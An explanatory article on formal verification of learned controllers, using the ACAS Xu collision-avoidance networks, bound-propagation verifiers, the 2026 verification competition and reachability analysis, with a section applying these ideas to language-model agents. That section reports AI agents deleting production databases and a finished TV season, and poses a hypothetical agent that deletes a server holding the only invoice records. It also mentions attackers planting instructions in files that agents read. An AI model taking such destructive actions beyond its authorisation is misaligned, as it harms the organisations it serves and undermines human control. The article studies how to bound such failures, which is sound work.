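# What frontier AI oversight could borrow from formal verification of learned controllers

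## What is a learned controller, and what does it mean to prove it safe?

A controller is a device or program that steers another system by choosing its inputs, as a thermostat does with a boiler or an autopilot with an aircraft. In a learned controller, a neural network makes the choice, and engineers train it on data instead of writing rules for it. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a stated requirement. For about fifteen years, researchers have tried to extend it to neural networks, including those that steer aircraft, cars and robots. Companies now also let language models operate software, accounts and servers. How far verification methods carry over to these models depends on assumptions that are easiest to see in a small system, where every quantity has a unit and a range.

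### ACAS Xu, a small learned controller

The standard example is ACAS Xu, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System for unmanned aircraft, which recommends turns when another aircraft comes near. The aircraft carrying ACAS Xu is called the ownship and the other the intruder. In control terms, the two aircraft are the plant, the system under control. A plant's state is the list of quantities that determine how it will respond to its next input. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes an encounter with seven quantities: the distance between the aircraft, the direction to the intruder and the intruder's heading (both measured from the ownship's heading), the two speeds, the seconds left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a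 weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees a second.

The original design uses a table rather than a network. Its designers computed a score for every advisory in every state of a large grid, and storing all the scores takes hundreds of gigabytes. Thinning the table by a factor of 180 still leaves more than 2 GB, and Julian and colleagues wanted something under 120 MB that would fit into older certified avionics. Memory is still limited in current systems. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the memory of a current flight management computer at 512 MB.

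Neural networks can compress the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype made of 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five numbers (the distance, the two angles and the two speeds) and returns a score for each of the five advisories. The advisory with the lowest score is chosen. The other two state variables, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the vertical-separation time (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks is used. Each network has 300 artificial neurons in six layers of 50. A neuron adds up its inputs using trained weights and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. These networks are for research. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) notes that they only approximate the certified tables, which hold the logic for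 actual operation.

ACAS Xu issues a new advisory at regular intervals. When the ownship turns, the distance and angles change, and the new values become the controller's next inputs. The controller and plant feed each other's inputs, so they form a closed loop. A mistake in a loop can grow, because one poor turn may put the aircraft where it needs a better second turn than the controller will give. When *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) examined the 45 networks, engineers still had no proof that aircraft following the networks' advice would stay apart, whatever their starting positions.

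### Tests and proofs

A safety specification is a precise statement of the states or action sequences that must never occur. For the whole loop of ACAS Xu it is easy to put into words: no collision, whatever the starting position. For a single network it pairs a condition on the inputs with a condition on the outputs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten of these. Their third, φ3, concerns an intruder straight ahead and coming closer, and its input condition is a box with five sides:

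- a distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet;
- an intruder within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of dead ahead;
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite;
- an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second;
- an intruder speed of at least 960 feet per second.

For every input in the box, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

A test of φ3 picks one point in the box, runs the network and checks the output. Testing ten values of each of the five inputs would take 100,000 tests and leave the points in between unchecked. A proof covers every point in the box, and Katz and colleagues obtained one for each of the 42 networks to which φ3 applies. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues judged that insufficient because a network is a continuous function and can go wrong between any two tested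 points.

Average scores are a poor substitute for proof. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks with the tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables on 92 to 99 percent of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but on only 57 to 70 percent of states where it was a turn. (Julian and colleagues had reported 90 to 94 percent on turning advisories for an earlier single network.) Departing from the table does not necessarily cause a collision, and in simulations by Julian and colleagues the network did better than the table on most measures. But the five networks matched the tables least often where a wrong answer is most dangerous, and an overall accuracy figure would have hidden this.

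Deliberately searching for failures works better than random testing but has the same limitation. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) calls this search falsification and notes that one counterexample refutes the specification, while failing to find one proves nothing. Testing can prove a controller safe only when the set of inputs is finite and small enough to test in full. Christensen and colleagues do this for simplified systems related to ACAS Xu. They test every point of a grid and store the correct advisory wherever the network errs, which guarantees the correct advisory at each grid point.

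φ3 also guarantees fairly little. At the speeds in the box, the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart, and a turn of 3 degrees a second can hardly help any more. The proof rules out a gross error by the network, but it doesn't show that the network's advice keeps two aircraft apart. Showing that would require analyzing the whole control loop, with a model of how aircraft move. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when someone has connected it to the requirements of the system around the model.

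### Sound, complete and over-approximate

Most proofs about networks use bounds that are wider than the true range. Consider a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons. One computes max(0, *x*), the other computes max(0, −*x*), and the network adds them. The output is the absolute value of *x*, so it lies between 0 and 1. A quick verifier might bound each neuron separately between 0 and 1, then add these bounds to get an interval from 0 to 2. That interval is an over-approximation, a set that contains every possible behaviour and perhaps some impossible ones. Here, outputs above 1 are impossible because the two neurons are never both positive.

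The quick verifier can prove that the output stays below 3. The output also stays below 1.5, but the verifier can't prove this and returns "unknown". It is sound, meaning that it never declares a false property proved, since bounds that are too wide can only make it miss proofs. It is not complete, because a complete verifier always proves or refutes the property, given enough time. Treating negative and positive *x* separately fixes this example, because one neuron is always zero in each half and the verifier can then compute the exact range.

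For safety, soundness matters more than completeness. In the field's annual competition, which still uses ACAS Xu as a benchmark, a correct answer earns 10 points, no answer earns none and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Even when a method is sound, the program that implements it may not be. Katz and colleagues proved their method sound and complete, but their implementation rounds numbers for speed, and they say it therefore lacks that guarantee.

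### An agent with the keys to the servers

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, which are programs it can run, and reading the results. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes such an agent in terms of control theory. The world has a true state, which the agent observes only through text that depends on it, such as the source of a web page. The agent's action is a sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A failure set contains the states that must never occur. The paper defines this set by outcomes, such as a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living, so harmless-looking text with a ruinous effect still counts as a failure.

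Suppose a company lets an agent change its 40 cloud servers, the rented computers that run its website and databases, and asks it to lower the monthly bill. The agent calls a tool that returns text listing each server's name, size, label and recent traffic. One server is labeled "test" and has had almost no traffic for a week, so the agent calls another tool to delete it. The bill falls, and the next listing shows 39 servers. Now suppose the label was out of date and the server held the only copy of last year's invoices. Deleting it would then have been a disaster, but the agent would have seen the same listing beforehand, because two different states of the system can produce the same observation.

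| Term | ACAS Xu | Cloud-server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Two aircraft | Servers, disks, accounts, and the staff and customers who use them |
| Observation | Sensor estimates of distance, angles and speeds | Text that tools return |
| Action | One of five advisories | A tool call, written as text |
| Memory between steps | The previous advisory | Everything in the agent's context, plus any saved notes |
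| Safety specification | The aircraft never collide | No deletion of production data without a backup under 24 hours old and a named employee's approval |

Such mistakes do happen. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that confused a production environment with a test environment and destroyed a database. Backups saved only part of the data. In Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished season.

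The specification in the table also depends on history. The same deletion call is allowed after a backup and an approval, but forbidden before then. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which presents a program for checking agents' tool calls, notes that a well-formed call for a customer-service action, such as a refund, may still be inadmissible because of the records behind the tool, earlier actions or a missing authorisation.

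There is some disagreement about which part of an agent to call the controller. The model runs inside a harness, ordinary software that assembles its input, executes its tool calls and records the results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls the harness the controller because it decides how the system responds when something goes wrong. For proofs, the model is the better candidate. It chooses the next tool call, as the ACAS Xu networks choose the next advisory, and it is the part whose behaviour nobody wrote by hand. The harness then connects the model to the rest of the control loop, and engineers can inspect it like any other program.

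The vocabulary of control theory is easier to apply to AI agents than its mathematics. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, describe each feature of an agent in control terms: memory becomes an internal state, tool results become delayed inputs, and a change of goal becomes a change in what the controller optimises. However, the system being controlled in their model is physical and obeys a differential equation, and they set the term for ambiguity in human language to zero, leaving it for later work. The cloud account has no such equation, and much of what reaches the agent is human language. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its effect there. Moving an intruder by one foot barely changes an encounter, but changing one character in a server's name can turn a harmless deletion into the loss of a customer database.

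### What present oversight can and cannot bound

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Their developers, sometimes with outside evaluators, test them before release, monitor them in use and publish reports on the risks they find. This evidence can support a statistical claim. If the server agent completes 3,000 independent test tasks without a forbidden deletion, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about one in 1,000 on tasks drawn in the same way. A company that ran 100,000 such tasks a year could still see nearly 100 forbidden deletions. The 3,000 clean runs set no limit on the failure rate for other kinds of tasks, such as those after a change of cloud provider or those where an attacker has planted instructions in a file the agent reads. Monitoring adds evidence only about situations that have already come up, and a risk report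 can be no stronger than the tests and records behind it.

Christensen and colleagues describe guidance in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks for evidence that a system behaves stably across its entire operational design domain, the stated conditions under which the system's safety argument applies. No finite set of tests can supply that evidence for a large input space.

Engineers have three families of techniques for assuring the safety of learned controllers beyond the cases they have tested. Network verification proves that a network's outputs meet a specification for every input in a stated set. Reachability analysis computes a set containing every state the closed-loop system can reach from given starting states, then checks that the set contains no failure states. Runtime assurance monitors an unproven learned controller during operation and switches to a simpler,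 verified fallback controller when danger is near. The standard design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture.

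## How is a property of a neural network proved?

Network verification sets the aircraft aside and treats the network alone, as a mathematical function *f*. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the claim to be proved as

∀ *x* ∈ *X*: *ψ*(*f*(*x*)),

where *X* is the set of inputs and *ψ* is the condition on the output. For φ3, the ACAS Xu property about an intruder dead ahead, *X* is the five-sided box, and *ψ* forbids "clear of conflict" from having the lowest score. A verifier works on the opposite claim, that some *x* in *X* breaks the condition. Finding such an *x* gives a counterexample, and showing that none exists gives a proof.

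φ3 has a precise input set because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. Nobody can write down the set of all pictures of a stop sign. For image classifiers, researchers therefore mostly verify local robustness: *X* contains every input within a distance *ε* of one given picture, and the network must give all of them the same label. Both kinds of property come down to comparing scores. As LeCates and Wu (2026) describe in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, a verifier can append a final layer that computes the difference between two scores. It then only has to bound that one number.

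A network small enough to verify by hand shows how the methods differ. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between −1 and 1, and its output is

*f* = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂).

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, *z*), which the ACAS Xu neurons also apply. The specification is that *f* never exceeds 2.5. It holds because the largest value of *f* is 2, but some methods fail to prove it.

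### Why there is no fast method for every network

A ReLU neuron is active when its input is positive and inactive otherwise. Once the state of every neuron is known, the network is a linear function. Linear programming, the standard way to optimise a linear function under linear constraints, then quickly determines whether the property holds. But *n* neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network.

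Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds solutions quickly in every case, and a fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them. Checking is easy here because one can simply run the network on the proposed counterexample. For the hard direction, Katz and colleagues turned a known NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause becomes

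1 − ReLU(1 − (*a* + *b* + (1 − *c*))),

which equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it does not. The network adds up all the clauses. A puzzle with *n* clauses has a solution exactly when some input brings the total to *n*, so a fast verifier would also be a fast puzzle solver.

The proof works only if each input is 0 or 1, although a network also accepts any value in between. Katz and colleagues add neurons to restrict the inputs to 0 and 1, but the published version also allows ½. The theorem still holds, because the proof can be repaired by requiring *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) to be zero, which happens only at 0 and 1.

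NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables and known answers. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools decided all 100.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, extends the simplex method for linear programming. It gives each neuron one variable for the value before the ReLU and another for the value after it, and temporarily allows the two values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations one at a time. If it has corrected the same neuron five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one where that neuron is active and one where it is inactive. Often, only about a tenth of the neurons needed splitting. Reluplex answered all eight simple test queries within four hours each, while the best general-purpose solver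 answered three.

Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex on 171 pairs of a property and a network, covering ten ACAS Xu properties. It proved the property in 130 cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The finished runs took about ten days of computing in total. Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 were to φ2, which requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. The specification was at fault in those cases. Katz and colleagues judged the networks' behaviour acceptable because the networks favour repeating the previous advisory, which may have been a turn. The remaining counterexample was a real departure from the original table, which simulations had also shown, and the team planned to retrain the network.

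### Bounding the output with intervals and lines

Most current verifiers begin with bounds instead of cases. The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network. If a layer computes *y* = *Wx* + *b*, and its inputs lie between *l* and *u*, then its outputs lie between

*W*⁺*l* + *W*⁻*u* + *b* and *W*⁺*u* + *W*⁻*l* + *b*,

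where *W*⁺ keeps only the positive weights and *W*⁻ only the negative ones. In the small network, both *x*₁ + *x*₂ and *x*₁ − *x*₂ lie between −2 and 2. After the ReLU, each neuron lies between 0 and 2, so *f* lies between 0 and 4. The bound of 4 is valid, but too loose to prove *f* ≤ 2.5. To reach 4, *x*₂ would have to be 1 in the first neuron and −1 in the second, and intervals do not record that both neurons share the same *x*₂.

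Linear bound propagation keeps this information. The best-known version is CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* < 0 < *u*,

*λz* ≤ ReLU(*z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

where the slope *λ* can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. A neuron whose input cannot change sign needs no approximation, because it is already linear. CROWN then substitutes these lines backward from the output to the inputs and fills in the input ranges only at the end.

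In the example, *l* = −2 and *u* = 2, so ReLU(*z*) ≤ *z*/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

*f* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two *x*₂ terms cancel, which brings the bound down from 4 to 3. The remaining error comes from the lines. When both inputs are 1, the second neuron receives zero and outputs zero, but its upper line allows 1. So linear bounds can't prove *f* ≤ 2.5 either.

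In a deeper network, the lines for each neuron depend on *l* and *u*, the limits of its input, and tighter limits give tighter lines. LeCates and Wu's program starts with intervals, runs a separate backward pass for each hidden layer that still contains neurons of unknown sign, and then bounds the output.

Choosing the slope *λ* well can tighten the bounds further. A method called α-CROWN tunes the slope of each uncertain neuron by gradient descent, the technique also used to train networks. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, but a poor choice gives a looser one. For the lower bound of *f*, setting both slopes to 1 gives 2*x*₁, which can be as low as −2, while setting both to 0 gives the exact minimum, 0.

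Tuning the lower slopes doesn't improve the upper bound of 3, because that bound depends only on the upper lines, which are fixed. As LeCates and Wu explain, lower slopes affect an upper bound only through neurons that have negative coefficients. If the network subtracted its second neuron instead of adding it, a lower slope of 1 would give an upper bound of 3, while any slope up to ½ would give the true maximum, 2.

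### Splitting into cases

Linear bounds fail in the example because the neurons' signs are uncertain. Branch and bound removes this uncertainty gradually. The verifier picks an uncertain neuron, treats its active and inactive cases separately and computes new bounds for each. It drops any case in which the bound proves the property and splits the others again.

The verifier starts by splitting on the first neuron, whose input is *x*₁ + *x*₂. If this sum is negative, the neuron outputs zero, and *f* is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2, so this case needs no further splitting. If the sum is zero or more, the neuron outputs the sum unchanged, and the linear bound for *f* is still 3, so the verifier splits this case on the second neuron. When both neurons are active, *f* = 2*x*₁ ≤ 2. When only the first is active, *f* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ 2. Every case now has a bound of 2, which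 proves *f* ≤ 2.5 after checking three final cases instead of four.

Given enough time, this procedure is complete for ReLU networks, because splitting every uncertain neuron leaves only linear problems. Solving a new linear program for each case could be slow, so β-CROWN builds the splits into the bounds instead. On the side where *x*₁ + *x*₂ ≥ 0, an upper bound stays valid if we add *β*(*x*₁ + *x*₂) to it, for any *β* ≥ 0. The verifier tunes *β* together with the slopes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a graphics processor (GPU) can then bound thousands of cases at once.

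A verifier can also split the input set. This is practical for ACAS Xu, where halving the range of all five inputs makes 32 smaller boxes. It is infeasible for an image with 150,000 input values, where halving every range would make 2^150,000 boxes.

The 2026 competition gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN without branching. It proved 544 properties, while the winner, which adds branch and bound to the same kinds of bounds, proved 1,982. The comparison somewhat understates how many properties bounds alone can prove, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed those that plain CROWN could prove.

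### The competition of 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has run every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances are grouped into benchmarks, and the time limits in each benchmark should total at most six hours. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Teams choose their tools' settings and can tune them to the benchmarks, so the results show how well the tools perform when experts configure them.

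The 2026 winner was α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Nearly a third of the instances came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters each, and it decided all of those instances. Without that benchmark, the share of instances it decided falls from 94 to 91 percent. Of the 209 instances it failed to decide correctly, 200 involved image classifiers, including 77 that involved two small vision transformers.

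ACAS Xu is now easy for verification tools. Three tools solved all 186 of its instances, including those on which Reluplex had timed out, with a time limit of under two minutes per instance. The winning tool typically took about two seconds or less, though it ran on much faster hardware than Reluplex had.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Instances α,β-CROWN decided |
|---|---|---|---|
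| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Two-level lattice (synthetic) | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

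Difficulty depends less on a network's size than on how many neurons can change state somewhere in *X*, and a small enough *X* leaves most of them fixed even in a huge network. The 18 VGG16 properties range from changes to a single pixel to bounded changes in all 150,528 input values. Each covers only inputs close to one image. Another benchmark, for a robot's camera, allows movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. These results are far from a proof that a network with 138 million parameters behaves well in general. When Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once, which requires comparing two copies of the network, they succeeded only on small networks.

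Verifiers can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. For a new benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University posed 10,000 queries about each of six image classifiers with state-of-the-art certified robustness. The queries allowed every pixel value to shift by between 1 and 8 steps out of 255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the verifier α,β-CROWN failed to finish 2,994 of the 60,000. It timed out most often on a widened version of one network. The wider network classified more unaltered pictures correctly than the original (85.4 against 83.5 percent), but the verifier could certify fewer (60.3 against 66.0 percent). Timeouts rose from 6.6 to 14.3 percent, more than the fall in certified pictures, so the wider network may be just as robust even though the verifier could not prove it.

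Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It decided 3,108 instances, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong results. Their group's older tool, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 wrong results. An AI agent can evidently write a competitive verifier now, although vibecheck mostly combines known techniques and has the same limits as its rivals.

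The competition has grown. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) lists eight tools and 12 benchmarks in the main track. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven ranked tools and 16 benchmarks. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won all three years. Because the benchmarks change, the scores do not measure progress from year to year. The size of the largest network is a better guide, and it has not changed since the VGG16 benchmark was introduced in 2022.

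### What limits scale

Interval propagation gives looser bounds in deeper networks because each layer ignores how its inputs depend on one another and passes ranges that are already too wide to the next layer. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the width can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They measured this in networks that recognise handwritten digits by replacing full linear bounds with intervals in some of the hidden layers. With two layers of 256 neurons, the output bounds matched the full linear bounds almost exactly. With four layers they were off by about 4 to 6, and with six layers they were off by more than 700, which is too much to compare the scores of two digits.

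Splitting can make up for loose bounds, but each additional neuron whose input can change sign may double the number of cases. The 2026 competition included networks that a program called Relusplitter had rewritten to have more of these neurons while computing exactly the same function. The two best tools still decided all 120 instances in this benchmark, while PyRAT, which came third overall, decided 94. So the time a proof takes depends on both the function a network computes and how the network represents it.

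GPU memory is the third constraint. Standard programs keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on one GPU. The weights of a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB. Companies that train large models get around this by sharding, or dividing the model among several processors. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried sharding for verification, using two GPUs.

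The first method divides both the weights and the bound coefficients. It cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 GB on a network with one wide hidden layer, but in deeper networks it has to use intervals for some hidden layers, which produced the loose bounds above. The second method divides only the weights and reassembles each layer when the computation reaches it. Its bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from a single GPU, and it reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 percent on wide networks.

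These savings disappeared with branch and bound, because the verifier then stores separate slopes for every uncertain neuron in every case it is working on. In one digit classifier, the weights took 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Dividing the weights saved no memory, and communication between the GPUs added about 4 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the slopes should be divided next. More GPUs would then let a verifier handle larger networks or more cases at once, but the number of cases could still grow exponentially.

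### When the verifier is wrong

Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition returned at least one wrong result. The counts range from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, an early prototype. They include counterexamples that were missing or failed the organisers' check, and these errors are less dangerous than false proofs. Agate's developer traced its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The winner's one error came in a benchmark designed to catch unsound verifiers. Some of its properties have planted counterexamples that the usual search methods rarely find.

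Few benchmarks have known answers, so false proofs can go unnoticed. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. It may be right, but it gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks, and the competition has no way to check its proofs. Brix and colleagues report that the α,β-CROWN team had already found unsound results on the same benchmark in 2024, from Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The errors came from Marabou's use of a commercial optimiser, which could report that no counterexample existed where one was expected.

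Rounding is a subtler source of error. The mathematics of verification uses real numbers, but computers use floating point, a format that stores only a limited number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) explains that the result of a sum can then depend on the order of the operations. In ordinary double precision, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on two machines, and both might differ from the output of the function that the verifier analysed.

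An attacker can exploit this gap. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs that break robustness claims made by a complete verifier. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong answers. They propose that verifiers either model rounding exactly or allow a safe margin for it. But LeCates and Wu state that the guarantees of their program, like those of other leading tools, hold only up to rounding. PyRAT's developers claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic, but only when the tool runs on a CPU rather than a GPU.

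The 2026 competition changed its rules for the same reason. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that broke a specification's limits by up to a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Now a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly. If its output does so only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

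A more direct approach is to verify the code that will run. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) presents 912 test problems written in C, so that general software verifiers can examine every rounding step. The largest network has about 170,000 parameters, roughly an eight-hundredth as many as VGG16.

A verifier can guard against its own errors by producing a proof that a separate program can check. Anyone can already check a counterexample by running the network on it. A proof of *f* ≤ 2.5 for the small network would list the three final cases and the inequality that bounds *f* in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and redo the arithmetic with exact fractions. The checker could be far simpler than the verifier, and nobody would need to trust the GPU code that found the proof.

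Katz and colleagues proposed such proofs in 2017. The competition does not yet require them, but Ladner and colleagues name them as a long-term goal for it. One obstacle is the size of the proofs. Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits to prove the first ACAS Xu property for 41 networks, and a checker would have to go through a similar number of cases. Even a checked proof applies only to the arithmetic it assumes. If the aircraft's computer rounds differently, the bounds need a margin large enough to cover the difference.

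## How is a controller proved safe over time?

Proofs about a network cover one decision at a time, but a collision results from a sequence of decisions. Suppose a specification like φ3 required a turn whenever an intruder is dead ahead. A network that alternated every second between strong left and strong right turns would satisfy the specification at each step, but the ownship would still fly almost straight into the intruder. A proof of safety over time therefore has to cover the closed loop.

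### ACAS Xu in closed loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the 45 ACAS Xu networks keep two aircraft apart. They made the generous assumptions that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft using ACAS Xu follows every advisory immediately. Each encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range. The encounter counts as a failure if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

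The method rounds the state before the networks receive it, at first to 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. All states in one cell of this grid then get the same advisory, so running the network once is enough to find it. The network's size and architecture don't matter to the analysis, which uses only the network's outputs.

The search runs backward from the collisions. Bak and Tran divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 cases, which differ in the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory, and whether the vertical gap was closing. For each case the program repeats three steps:

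1. It computes the exact set of states one second earlier that lead to the collision under the last advisory. During a steady turn the motion is linear in the positions and velocities, so one matrix multiplication reverses it.
2. It runs the networks on every rounded state in this set and keeps only the states where they would really have given that advisory.
3. It continues from the remaining states, another second back.

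If no states remain, that collision can't happen. If the search gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a path from a valid start to a collision.

The program usually found such a path in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the encounters on the original networks, without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the advisories turned it back into the intruder. In another, which lasted 159 seconds, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −π to π. Both angles mean "directly behind" but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran suspect this jump caused the collision.

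Random simulation would have missed most of this. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters with the aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 with the altitude gap closing. The same-altitude batches averaged 17 collisions each, and the others averaged 0.07. In the 300 million simulations, no ownship flying faster than 452 feet per second collided, but the backward search found collisions at 882 and 964 feet per second.

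The method can also prove safety. With a finer grid and the ownship's speed restricted to 1,000–1,200 feet per second, it took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors to rule out every collision. The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs too. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in half a second, so a collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran note that slightly enlarging the sets would cover the time between checks.

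### Forward reachability

A forward analysis starts from a set *X*₀ of possible starting states and follows the rule

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*x*(*t*), *π*(*x*(*t*))),

where *π* is the controller and *f* gives the plant's next state. For a system with finitely many states, a model checker can explore every possible execution, as Manganaris and colleagues describe. Positions and speeds take infinitely many values, so a reachability tool has to move whole sets. It computes a set *X*₁ that contains the successor of every state in *X*₀, then *X*₂ from *X*₁, and so on. If none of these sets touches the failure set, the controller is safe for that number of steps. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how the verifier α,β-CROWN can compute each step. It treats the controller and the plant as one function and bounds its output, as it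 would for a network alone.

Each set may be an over-approximation, but the excess carries over into the next step and can grow, which engineers call the wrapping effect. Suppose the closed loop rotates the state by 45 degrees about the origin at every step, and *X*₀ is the square from −1 to 1 on both axes. After one step, the true set is the same square standing on a corner, and it reaches √2 along each axis. The smallest upright box around it runs from −√2 to √2 on both axes. The corners of this box contain states that the system can't reach, but the next step rotates the whole box and draws a new one around the result. The width grows by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps, the true square is back where it began, while the box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times too wide. If the failure set were a small region 10 units from the origin, the system would never come near it, but the tool couldn't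 prove that.

Tools reduce it by using more flexible shapes than boxes.

| Shape | How a computer stores it | The square after eight steps | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Lower and upper limits for each variable | 16 times too wide | Loses every relation between variables |
| Zonotope | A centre plus several vectors, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1 | Exact | Always symmetric, so half of one is often not a zonotope |
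| Star set | A centre and vectors whose factors satisfy a list of linear inequalities | Exact | Needs linear programming, and exact analysis may need very many sets |
| Taylor model | A polynomial in the starting state plus an error interval | Exact, apart from rounding | Polynomials get long with many variables |

The tool can rotate a zonotope exactly by rotating its centre and its vectors. ReLU neurons are harder to handle because they bend the set where their input crosses zero. A star set can represent the two halves exactly by adding one inequality to each, but the number of sets may double with every uncertain neuron. An ordinary zonotope stays in one piece and grows to cover the bend. Taylor models suit plants with curved motion, such as a car whose position depends on the sine of its heading.

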